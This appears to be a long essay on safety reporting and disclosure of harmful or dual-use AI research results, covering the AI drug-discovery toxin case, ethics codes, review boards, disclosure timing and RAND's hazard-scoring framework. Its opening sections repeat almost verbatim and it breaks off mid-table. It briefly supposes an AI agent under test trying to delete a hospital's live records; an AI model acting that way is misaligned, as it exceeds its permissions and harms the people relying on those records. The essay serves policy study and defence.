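# Safety reporting in AI-based research: whether researchers should disclose harmful or dual-use results, and by what procedures

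## The duty to recognise harm and the missing rules for reporting it

Safety reporting in AI-based research means telling someone who can act that a project has produced a result others could misuse or has itself done harm. AI-based research includes work that uses AI as a tool, such as computer-aided drug design, and work that studies AI systems, such as probing a chatbot for dangerous knowledge. Professional codes for both kinds of work include a duty to look out for harm, but they give far less guidance on whom to tell, how serious the matter has to be, how soon to report it and in what form. Biologists have worked on these questions for decades, and the US government issued a new policy for the life sciences in 2026. Some legislatures have also begun to require incident reports, mainly from companies that build or sell AI. A university group or small firm that produces a dangerous result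 on a computer may well be covered by neither the life sciences policy nor the incident-reporting laws.

### The drug-discovery case

The best-known example comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company that uses machine learning to look for new medicines. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to speak at a 2021 conference about how such tools might be misused. To prepare, the company's researchers took software that normally steers away from toxic molecules and had it look for them instead. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, reports in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the software produced 40,000 candidate molecules in less than six hours. They included known chemical warfare agents and new structures that the software rated as even more toxic,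 though nobody made or tested any of the molecules.

Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Ekins described the exercise in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. They withheld details of the method from readers but showed them to the journal's reviewers. They also admitted how unprepared they had been. King's College London quotes them in *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) as saying that drug designers get no training in thinking about misuse, and that "it is not even required for machine learning research". They recommended, among other measures, a reporting structure or hotline to the authorities for lapses and for cases where someone is developing toxic molecules with no therapeutic purpose.

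The authors and the journal more or less improvised the handling of the article. According to Ekins, Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the text before submission. The authors had already cut some details, and the editor and reviewers then removed more. Publication took five months, and the article came out by accident, before anyone had told the authors. Those Ekins lists as taking an interest from 2022 onwards include White House staff, the FBI, which telephoned, and the Australia Group (a forum of governments that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological weapons materials).

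So the article did get outside scrutiny from a government laboratory, but because that laboratory had asked for the talk. A team that came across the same result during ordinary work would have had no obvious equivalent of Spiez to write to. Ekins now calls for oversight of in silico research, which is done entirely by computation with no laboratory experiment, and for an assessment of benefits and risks before such work starts. He also asks whether the article should have been published at all.

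The danger of the result is open to dispute. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) thought the alarm unreasonable because the world already has so many chemical warfare agents. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, takes the middle position that the exercise showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design system, but not whether the particular molecules were toxic. That reading of the evidence seems right to me, but the reporting problem remains. The authors had to judge the danger themselves, with whatever help they could find, because nobody else was responsible for doing so.

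## The duty to recognise harm and the missing rules for reporting it

Safety reporting in AI-based research means telling someone who can act that a project has produced a result others could misuse, or that the work itself has done harm. AI-based research includes work that uses AI as a tool, such as computer-aided drug design, and work that studies AI systems themselves, such as probing a chatbot for dangerous knowledge. Under professional codes, people in both lines of work are expected to look out for harm, but the codes give far less guidance on whom to tell, how serious the matter has to be, how soon to report it and in what form. Biologists have worked on these questions for decades, and the US government issued a new policy for the life sciences in 2026. Some legislatures have also begun to require incident reports, mainly from companies that build or sell AI. A university group or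 small firm that gets a dangerous result from computer-based work may well fall outside both the policy and these reporting laws.

### The drug-discovery case

The best-known example comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company that uses machine learning to look for new medicines. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to speak at a 2021 conference about how people might misuse such tools. To prepare, its researchers took software that normally avoids toxic molecules and had it search for them instead. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, reports in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the software generated 40,000 candidate molecules in less than six hours. Nobody made or tested these molecules, which included known chemical warfare agents and new structures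 that the software rated as even more toxic.

Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Ekins described the exercise in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. They withheld details of the method from readers but let the journal's reviewers see them. They also acknowledged how unprepared they had been. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (King's College London, 2022) quotes them as saying that drug designers get no training in thinking about misuse, and that "it is not even required for machine learning research". Among other measures, they recommended a reporting structure or hotline to the authorities, for lapses and for cases where someone is developing toxic molecules with no therapeutic purpose.

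The authors and the journal more or less improvised the handling of the article. According to Ekins, Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the text before submission. The authors had already cut some details, and the editor and reviewers then removed more. Publication took five months, and the article came out by accident, before anyone had told the authors. Ekins says that those who took an interest from 2022 onwards included White House staff, the FBI, which telephoned, and the Australia Group, a forum of governments that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological weapons materials.

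The article got outside scrutiny from a government laboratory because that laboratory had asked for the talk. A team that came across the same result during ordinary work would have had no obvious equivalent of Spiez to write to. Ekins now calls for oversight of in silico research (research done wholly by computation) and for an assessment of benefits and risks before such work starts. He also asks whether the article should have been published at all.

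The danger posed by the result is disputed. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, thought the alarm unreasonable because the world already has many chemical warfare agents. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, argues more narrowly that the exercise showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design system, but not whether the particular molecules were toxic. That is probably the fairest reading of the evidence, but it does not solve the reporting problem. The researchers had to judge the danger themselves, with whatever help they could find, because nobody else was responsible for doing so.

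### What there is to report

The toxic molecules were a dual-use result, meaning a finding, dataset, model or method that serves a legitimate purpose but could also do serious harm. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a 2026 paper, gives the example of a model that designs antibodies against influenza and could equally help someone make a virus more dangerous. Biosecurity specialists use a narrower term, dual-use research of concern (DURC), for life sciences research whose results someone could misapply to cause serious harm with little or no modification. The usual example is work that makes an animal virus spread more easily between mammals. Dual-use risks have received less attention in chemistry than in biology, so *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, also from 2026, adapts the biologists' label for machine learning in chemistry.

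A dual-use result usually carries an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as a working recipe for a poison. Researchers can respond to this risk without withholding the result entirely by using controlled access, in which the holder gives sensitive data, code or models only to vetted users under agreed terms, much as a hospital might let approved researchers query its patient records.

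A researcher might instead find a dangerous capability or a flaw in an AI model, such as a public chatbot that gives competent help with a cyberattack, or a kind of request that gets past its safety filter. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, from 2025, applies the biosecurity idea to models trained on biological data, and argues for testing them before release for capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The owner of the model is often a frontier developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains the most capable general-purpose models. (Laws define the term by computing power and sometimes revenue.) The natural course for a flaw of this sort is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher first tells those who can fix the problem and publishes after they have had time to act. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the company's researchers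 did this with a biosecurity weakness, holding back publication until protections were in wide use.

An adverse outcome occurs when the research itself harms participants, outsiders or systems, or nearly does. For example, a study chatbot might give a depressed volunteer bad advice that makes their condition worse. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when an AI agent under test tries to delete a hospital's live records and a permission setting stops it. The term "incident" is broader and covers any event in which an AI system caused harm or could readily have done so, whether or not it happened during research. A driverless car hitting a cyclist is an incident in this sense.

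Model flaws, adverse outcomes and dual-use results are worth distinguishing because different people need the report in each case. The owner of a flawed model can often repair it, but needs the technical details to do so. After an adverse outcome, there may be someone to treat or compensate, and a board can halt the study. A dual-use result may have no owner, no victim yet and nothing to patch, and spreading its technical details could enable harm. A reporting rule written for one of these cases can therefore be useless or even harmful in another.

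### What the professional codes ask for

Three codes cover many of the people who do this work. The *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (ACM, 2018), from the main professional society for computing, addresses everyone from students to practising engineers. *The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (ALLEA, 2023), from the federation of European academies, covers all disciplines and both public and private research. The NeurIPS Code of Ethics applies to papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, describe it as the product of several years' work. A usable reporting rule would need to specify a recipient, a threshold, a deadline and a form.

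| Code | Recipient | Threshold | Deadline | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | "Appropriate parties", not further identified | Any sign of a system risk that might result in harm; "major risk" | None | None |
| ALLEA | None | None | None | None |
| NeurIPS | The conference and the paper's readers; the system's owner for security flaws | Known or anticipated consequences | In effect, the submission date | Checklist or a section of the paper |

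The ACM Code of Ethics comes closest to imposing a duty to report. Under principle 1.2, a computing professional must report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm", and may need to blow the whistle if leaders do nothing. The professional should assess the situation first, under the same principle, because careless reporting can itself do damage. Principle 2.5 calls for extraordinary care with machine learning and requires reports of major risks.

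These rules assume that whoever finds a defect is an employee with a manager to tell. That fits an engineer in a large company fairly well, but it fits a professor badly and the head of a small drug-discovery firm even worse, since he is the leader who would receive the report. It is also unclear whether a list of molecules counts as a "system risk". However, ACM states that its code is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems", and principle 3.7 gives computing professionals a duty to see that standards of care are developed where none exist. That principle concerns systems that have become part of society's infrastructure, but the same reasoning would extend fairly easily to this case.

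ALLEA asks less of researchers, who should "recognise and weigh potential harms and risks relating to their research and its applications" and mitigate them. The drug-discovery researchers arguably did all of that without having to tell anyone outside the company. ALLEA also lists withholding results without justification as an unacceptable practice. A researcher who withholds a dangerous finding presumably has a justification, but no one is assigned to accept or reject it. ALLEA gives hazardous results a single sentence, whereas for allegations of fraud or plagiarism it sets out principles on confidentiality, conflicts of interest, the presumption of innocence and the protection of whistle-blowers.

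The NeurIPS code has the most usable form, since authors can fill in a checklist. But the timing and audience of the disclosure are a problem, because the statement arrives with a finished paper, after collaborators may have passed the result around for months, and anyone can read it if the conference accepts the paper. This is fine for a biased hiring tool but may advertise the hazard of a dual-use result. NeurIPS does tell authors who expose a security vulnerability to follow the system owner's disclosure procedure, and it asks for safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse. Its hotline is for violations of the code, not dangerous findings. It also requires authors to supply enough information for others to reproduce their results, which the drug-discovery team, whose article is on the code's reading list, would have struggled to do because it withheld its method.

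### Why human-subjects review does not fill the gap

Universities already run a reporting system that has most of what the codes lack. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) approves and monitors research on people under federal regulations known as the Common Rule. According to the University of Maine's summary, one provision, 45 CFR 46.108, requires written procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects "or others". The reports go to the board, the institution's officials and the head of the relevant federal department or agency.

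The threshold for reporting is also fairly clear. University of Nevada, Reno's *730. Unanticipated Problems Involving Risks to Participants or Others* requires a prompt report of any adverse event that was unexpected, was related to the research and increased the risk to participants or others. Institutions can add their own deadlines. College of St. Scholastica's *SOP #24 Unanticipated Problems and Adverse Events* (2021) gives investigators at most two weeks after they identify a problem. These rules should work for the volunteer harmed by a study chatbot.

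Review by an institutional review board does not work for dual-use results, partly by design. When a board decides whether to approve a study under 45 CFR 46.111, it weighs the risks of the research itself. According to the eCFR text, it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Heidelberg University's copy of the rule includes the clause's example, effects on public policy. This suggests the drafters were thinking of boards that might block politically awkward studies, and there is a good case for preventing that. But the wording is general, so it also covers misuse of a finding by a stranger years later.

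Much AI-based research never reaches a review board. The drug-discovery exercise involved no human subjects, only software and public data about molecules. Research on data about people can also avoid review if nobody can identify them from the data. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by the US health department's advisory committee on human research (SACHRP), acknowledges that the findings of such work may still harm groups or communities, and leaves the problem to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors jointly. Because they share the responsibility, it is hard to say which of them has failed to meet it.

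SACHRP did recommend that all boards go further than the regulations require and consider risks to people outside a study when those risks are more than minimal, as it noted many already do. But its examples are mostly people close to the research, such as a participant's sexual partner or family, and it suggested judging risks partly by how foreseeable they are and how directly the research causes them. Deliberate misuse by an unknown third party would tend to rank low on both criteria, however severe the harm.

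Ethics boards and researchers may also lack the expertise to recognise or prevent misuse. ACM's booklet contains an invented case in which a medical researcher, Quinn, builds a tool that links anonymous genetic, clinical and social-media data. The ethics board has approved the study, and Quinn wants to release the code so that others can check it for bugs. ACM advises Quinn to go back to the board first, and to consider sharing the code only on request and under restricted terms. But it acknowledges that board members may lack the technical knowledge to see that releasing the code amounts to releasing the merged data. A specialised board does not automatically solve this. In Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025), the bioethicist David Magnus recalls that researchers going through Stanford's ethics review for AI projects asked for help in preventing misuse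 because they "had no idea of what to do". He and his colleagues wrote a framework for them in response.

### Declaring the use of AI is a different duty

Research has many rules on "AI disclosure", but nearly all of them require authors to say whether they used AI to write, code or analyse, not whether their results could cause harm. ALLEA, for example, counts hiding the use of AI in drafting a publication as a violation of research integrity. An author could comply fully by declaring that a language model edited the text, without mentioning that the dataset attached to the paper would be very useful to a poisoner.

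Work on declarations of AI use is much further along than work on safety reporting. Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*, are consulting on a worldwide standard for research articles. They propose that authors disclose AI use when it substantively shapes or replaces human judgement, or otherwise has a substantive influence on the research or its reporting. They also propose 18 categories of research task, and ask where in the article the statement should go and whether authors with nothing to declare should have to say so. Safety reporting leaves much the same questions open, but the risks they name are ones such as hallucination, bias, privacy and copyright, and do not include misuse of the findings.

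Experience with rules on declaring AI use suggests that requiring researchers to report harmful results may not be a quick fix. According to Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, every major publisher has required authors to declare AI use since 2023, but where the rate has been measured, only one to two percent of papers contain a declaration. They attribute this to incentives, since readers rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they learn that its author had AI assistance. An author who reports a dangerous result may lose the publication altogether.

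## Does disclosing a dangerous result reduce harm or increase it?

Disclosing a dangerous result informs the people who could prevent the harm ("defenders" in computer security) and may also inform people who want to cause it ("attackers"). Which side gains more varies a lot from one result to the next. "Disclosure" can also mean anything from emailing a regulator privately to releasing working code publicly, and some of the disagreement about whether it reduces harm arises because people mean different things by the word.

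### Why researchers publish dangerous results

The simplest argument for disclosure is that people cannot defend against a problem they have not heard of. In 2019 a University of Washington team built Grover, a language model designed to write fake news, and published the code so that others could study what a propagandist might use. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, draw on an interview with Rowan Zellers, one of Grover's makers, to explain the reasoning that malicious actors could easily build such a model anyway and that defenders need to know the attack to prepare for it. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, defended the full release of his own team's language model with a similar argument.

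Disclosure also lets other people check whether a result is dangerous. The claim can be wrong, and outsiders cannot repeat an experiment if they have not seen its method, as is the case with the 2022 drug-discovery article.

Disclosure also helps hold developers accountable. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws in them, and some AI researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings. If developers can decide what outsiders publish about their products, the public will mostly hear about the flaws that developers don't mind discussing.

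Governments need evidence too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models can enable people with limited bioscience training to perform at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks. The researchers recognised that the finding might interest people who would misuse it, but they published it because withholding it would hide a fast-changing risk from those who design training, access controls and regulation.

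### Why others hold back

Attackers also read papers, and even a paper with no usable instructions can show them which approach is worth their time. Biosecurity researchers call this an attention hazard. The novice study leaves out all operational detail, but most of the hazard comes from its main finding, because anyone who reads the abstract learns that a chatbot can stand in for some of the expertise they lack.

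Publication is also hard to undo. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes this point about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot recall every downloaded copy or ensure that every copy receives safety updates. Withholding a result leaves the researcher free to publish it later, which favours waiting when the danger is unclear. However, waiting can also cause harm if attackers already know the result.

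The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the most general version of the worry that disclosure increases harm. As *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) explains it, open science would become a weakness of civilisation if some technology allowed catastrophic destruction using widely available materials. The same paper cites Kapoor and colleagues for the opposing view that restricting access to capable AI concentrates power, and that broad access may speed up the discovery of countermeasures.

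In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. It called the staged release that followed "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term borrowed from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University then replicated the model and published their version to show that partial publication was futile. One of them complained that OpenAI's delay lasted several months, whereas disclosure of a software flaw is often delayed by about one month.

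### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe thought that people debating the release of GPT-2 were relying too heavily on ideas from computer security. They borrowed the concept of an offence-defence balance from international relations, where it means the relative ease of attacking and defending, and applied it to scientific knowledge. Their framework covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out the wider benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public oversight of laboratories, so a result that would help attackers more than defenders might still be worth publishing.

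Publishing a result adds little danger if attackers would have discovered it themselves or got it from each other anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, since a state propaganda agency may be able to rebuild a model from scratch but most fraudsters cannot. Publication most helps people in what they call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it.

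Researchers often also argue that another group will publish soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument and have researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Their approach is in tension with the consensus reported in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* that people should judge openness by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing alternatives already pose. By that standard, one more release can look harmless. The 2026 edition cites a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing AI-enabled biological tools as having high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

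When judging how much harm a disclosure would add, it makes sense to consider the tools that attackers can already download. But what rival laboratories release next year depends partly on the norm that researchers set now, so "someone else will release it anyway" is a poor basis for that norm.

The effect of disclosure depends partly on whether attackers and defenders can use the result. An attacker has to notice the research, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out. Finished code helps less skilled attackers, and trained models help those who cannot afford the computing. An original insight matters more to people who could write the code themselves. Defenders may gain less than expected, because some of them would have worked out the result anyway. A company the size of Facebook, for instance, employs many AI researchers to deal with misuse of its platform.

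Defensive knowledge can also help attackers. The Grover team found that their detector could spot articles written by Grover. But if an attacker first used the detector to filter out the obvious fakes, the remaining articles were harder to catch unless the detector was trained on many of them. This is a reason not to give the detector to everyone.

Whether disclosure reduces harm depends partly on whether a fix exists and spreads. Some weaknesses are superficial, but others are built into the way a system works. Even a good fix may not help if millions of people have to adopt it separately. In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible for publishing the result, but publishing is normal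 in computer security, the field he came from.

Nuclear research is the extreme case of disclosure increasing harm. Publishing work on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone survive them, because knowing how to design a centrifuge doesn't help people build shelters.

### Why software flaws are a misleading model

Nearly all these factors favor disclosing software flaws. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, because finding a bug is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. So there is a reasonable case for publishing once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

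AI misuse often exploits a weakness that nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and unlikely to be given up. A detector might help, but it could require monitoring private calls and would sometimes flag real people. Warning the public can also do harm, because people who learn to distrust fake material may start to distrust true material.

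Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research with misuse risks would do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They argue from analogy and a few examples, without measurements, and their argument does not apply equally to everything called AI. A flaw in a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers is much like a flaw in a website, because one company can fix it for everyone at once. The comparison fails for an open-weight model and does not apply at all to a list of toxic molecules.

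### A worked calculation

Shevlane and Dafoe give no equation, but their factors fit into a simple one:

*Net benefit of publishing = harm prevented by defenders − harm newly enabled for attackers*

Let *L* be the harm if attackers have the result, use it successfully and meet no defence. Let *a* be the chance that attackers who have it can use it, *q* the chance that they would have had it without publication, and *m* the share of the harm that defenders can remove once they know. To keep things simple, suppose that defenders would not have found the result themselves. Then:

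- Harm prevented = *q* × *m* × *a* × *L*
- Harm newly enabled = (1 − *q*) × (1 − *m*) × *a* × *L*

The table compares a flaw that a vendor can patch in weeks with a result that has no real fix. All the numbers are invented for illustration, with *L* at 1,000 units of harm and *a* at 0.5 throughout.

| Case | *q* | *m* | Harm prevented | Harm newly enabled | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
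| Patchable flaw, published once the patch is out | 0.6 | 0.9 | 270 | 20 | +250 |
| Patchable flaw, published at once | 0.6 | 0.3 | 90 | 140 | −50 |
| Result with no real fix, published | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 427.5 | −425 |

A few weeks' delay is enough to turn disclosing the patchable flaw from a net harm into a large net benefit. Defenders gain very little from disclosing the result with no real fix, because they can hardly reduce the danger.

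The two terms combine into *a* × *L* × (*q* + *m* − 1), so on these assumptions publication reduces harm only if *q* and *m* add up to more than one. The case for publishing therefore needs both "attackers know already" and "defenders can fix it" unless one of them is close to certain, though people often cite either as if it were enough. If there is no fix, full publication can at best do no harm, however likely attackers are to have the result. The size of the possible disaster affects how much care the decision deserves, but not whether publication reduces or increases harm.

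The formula's weak point is that nobody knows *q* or *m* precisely, least of all for a new kind of result. Still, it can help two people who disagree about publication find out which number they disagree about.

### To whom, when and in how much detail

The calculation above assumes that everyone learns everything at the same time, but researchers rarely have to choose between that and silence.

Reporting a dangerous result to the authorities is only a good idea if some authority can act on it. Suppose the researcher with the unfixable result writes privately to an agency that can watch for suspicious purchases, and this raises *m* from 0.05 to 0.3. If there is a 2% chance that the letter leaks to attackers, it prevents 15 units of harm and adds about 6. If the agency can do no more than defenders could before, the same letter prevents 2.5 units and adds about 9. These numbers are invented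 too, but they suggest that telling someone who can't act can be worse than telling nobody.

Finding the right recipient for a disclosure is not always easy, even when the affected product has an owner. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for disclosing vulnerabilities and 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities.

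The convention in computer security is to give vendors about 90 days before publishing a flaw, which leaves them time to write a patch but pressures them to do it quickly. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for this delay to work. Attackers must not already know of the flaw, the vendor must patch it before anyone else rediscovers it, and turning the released patch into an attack must take long enough for users to update.

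AI has weakened all three. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. In another case, he turned a published patch into a working attack in half an hour with a language model's help. A five-day embargo on a flaw in the Linux operating system ended within hours because other people had found and published the same class of flaw.

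In the formula, *q* has gone up, which strengthens the case for telling the vendor immediately. But *m* may have gone down, since attackers can now strike before most users have updated. Anand recommends shorter deadlines and faster patching, though faster patching may be harder to achieve. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models an organisation's repair work as a queue, and once flaws arrive faster than staff can deal with them, the backlog itself exposes the organisation to attack. In an article whose abstract appears in Schneier (2026), *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Melissa Hathaway calls for national and international coordination of patching and for investment in automated repair.

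Another response is to give defenders the AI model before everyone else. Landolt and colleagues model this as a game in which a laboratory picks a release schedule, and a defender and an attacker then race to patch or exploit each flaw. The defender needs more time, because a patch needs testing and users have to install it. Defenders do best when they get the model first, because releasing it to both sides at once, or to neither, leaves that disadvantage in place. The result assumes that attackers need less time and relies on estimates of AI capability from a panel of language models, so it is more useful for explaining why early access might help defenders than for proving that it does.

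Some real-world evidence comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. It gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese technology firms that could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a starting rate of 1.4%.

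The number of exploited flaws did not change, so disclosing more flaws was enough to lower the share that were exploited. It is safer to conclude that a large increase in disclosure did not bring more attacks. The evidence is also limited because Anthropic chose the firms, and Mosk could see when vendors released fixes but not when users installed them. Since the study covered only software flaws, it supports Shevlane and Dafoe's view of the easy case but has little bearing on results that nobody can patch.

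Developers can stage the release of a whole model in a similar way. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises them to begin with closed or controlled access and to release the weights only after enough time has passed without substantial harm.

A team can choose how much detail to publish, from the basic finding through the full results, the code, the data and the trained model to an easy-to-use tool. Each step lets less skilled people use the result, which raises *a*. The novice study stays near the start of this range, with aggregated results. Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest putting extra work into defensive tools and releasing those first. They caution that leaving out the code may only delay its availability, because a published idea often prompts other people to write it.

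### Whether secrecy protects the public or the company

Critics of restraint suspect that companies use safety as an excuse to withhold information that is embarrassing or profitable. *Security and Vendor response* (Saini, 2026) examines new commercial schemes that collect AI-discovered flaws in open-source software, develop fixes under embargo, and give them to paying subscribers or vetted members before the public. The companies argue that early publication now helps attackers more than defenders, and Saini concedes that this reasoning "is not obviously wrong". But no vendor publishes how long the public waits after members receive a fix, or what proportion of findings lead to a public fix, so outsiders cannot tell whether an embargo is a sensible precaution or a sales technique.

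Glasswing raises the same concern. Independent bug hunters had no access to the model, and neither did firms in China and Russia. Bug hunters who had worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and moved to other companies' software. This may be a good use of their time, since the model had not been used on that software, but it leaves fewer independent researchers checking some of the world's most important code.

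A related objection is that outsiders cannot judge a result they have not seen. This seems correct, and it is a serious problem for any company that says a result is too dangerous to publish, because the company has the best information about *q* and *m* and also the most to gain from a particular answer. But it does not follow that the company should publish everything. It could show the full result to an independent reviewer with no stake in the product, and tell the public that the result exists and why the details are missing. The objection is much stronger against a company that refuses to do this.

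*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the field rewards papers about attacks more than papers about defences. If so, it may be a long time before anyone works on a fix for a published attack, and *m* will then be lower than the researchers who published it hope. The paper accepts that attack research deserves more attention in some subfields, where people still do not understand the main threats, but argues that in others the main difficulty is now mitigation.

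### What AI researchers think

The survey closest to these questions is now rather old. Zhang and colleagues questioned 524 researchers in 2019, all of whom had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and reported the results in 2021. A strong majority thought machine-learning institutions should assess work for potential harms before publication. Respondents were more willing to say that researchers must always share a description of their methods and results than that they must always share code, data or trained models. This roughly matches Shevlane and Dafoe's ranking of outputs by how much they help less skilled people. Respondents had only moderate trust in most Western technology companies, which may matter if those companies do the reviewing.

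The closest update is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 4,260 responses collected in summer 2024. Most respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source, and two thirds agreed that AI systems' creators should be responsible for their real-world effects. When asked for their biggest worry, about 11% named malicious use, the largest category. So quite a few presumably favour open models while knowing that people will misuse them.

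The survey is a limited guide to the profession's views. Only about 5% of those invited completed it, and O'Donovan and colleagues did not define "open source", so respondents may have meant anything from free downloads to full publication of training data. The survey also did not ask about review before publication. The strong support that Zhang and colleagues found dates from before ChatGPT, when people were arguing about GPT-2, and could have risen or fallen since.

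## How a reportable result is recognised

Every reporting procedure depends on someone noticing that a result is dangerous enough to report. The drug-discovery team recognised its result easily because it had set out to find toxic molecules. A dangerous result from ordinary work is harder to spot among the harmless ones. Discussions at a US National Academies workshop suggested that most in silico biology is of low concern and that only a small portion clearly counts as dual-use research of concern. The researchers who most need help are probably those whose work looks worrying but doesn't clearly meet that definition.

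### Lists and scores

The simplest trigger is a list of agents or topics. Anyone can check whether anthrax, for example, is on it. Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, accept that lists make a policy easy to follow. But they argue that lists of pathogens cannot keep up with new technology and make people less watchful, partly because biologists increasingly use parts of one organism to give another new traits. They see lists as useful mainly for controlling access to whole organisms, for example through export controls. A list of chemical weapons would have caught some of the drug-discovery team's molecules, but not the new structures, which were arguably more alarming.

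A list of outcomes covers what a result could do, such as help a virus spread more easily, whichever virus it is. The 2026 US policy for the life sciences lists seven such outcomes. Pannu and colleagues take a similar approach to testing AI models. Their examples of dangerous capabilities include the design of more toxic molecules, so their approach would have covered the whole drug-discovery result, though they give toxins a lower priority than diseases that spread. The disadvantage is that somebody has to predict the outcome. For example, a model of how antibodies bind to a virus could arguably help someone design a virus that escapes those antibodies. Depending on how cautious they are, researchers using the list might report every such model or none.

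A risk score is an estimate of how likely misuse is and how much harm it would do. It can cover hazards that nobody thought to list, but it depends heavily on who does the scoring. James Diggans of the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience described this problem at a National Academies workshop. Twist and Microsoft had put a joint study through extensive review before publication, and the reviewers' opinions varied widely with their personal tolerance for risk. Diggans said the most cautious reviewers can have an outsized influence, because authors keep removing information until everyone is satisfied. He wanted shared categories of information hazard so that people could argue about them constructively.

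An outcome list is probably the best trigger for taking a closer look, with a score to help decide what to do next.

### RAND's framework, step by step

RAND, an American research organisation, has developed a system for scoring information hazards in its own biosecurity projects, including hazards from AI in biology. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* and warn that it would need some adaptation to be sufficient for laboratory experiments.

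The project team submits the Part I form with its proposal and can usually complete it in less than half an hour. The team first states whether it is likely to discover a new kind of information hazard, create a new instance of a known kind, or make an existing hazard worse. If it answers "no", it can skip the remaining hazard questions. If it answers "yes" or "maybe", it describes the information, who could misuse it and how severe the harm might be, then proposes precautions and a plan for sharing the results. The team also describes the project's benefits, including unrelated ones that the world would lose if the project didn't go ahead.

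The organisation's leaders decide whether to approve the project and on what conditions. In difficult cases they can convene an "independent review entity", made up of experts from inside and outside the organisation, but they don't have to take its advice.

Part II is due within eight weeks of the project's start and no later than its midpoint. By then the team should have a better idea of what it is producing. The form has 16 questions and takes about an hour. Four of the answers are likelihood scores from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly"), on a scale adapted from one used by US intelligence analysts. The team then considers how well anyone could prevent, detect, trace or limit misuse, and gives four impact scores from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Researchers can answer "I don't know" to questions about managing the consequences, which the leaders are supposed to examine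 in more detail.

The team averages each set of scores, converts the averages to the framework's "anchored" scores, and looks these up in a five-by-five matrix of likelihood and impact. Each cell belongs to one of four risk groups.

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restriction |
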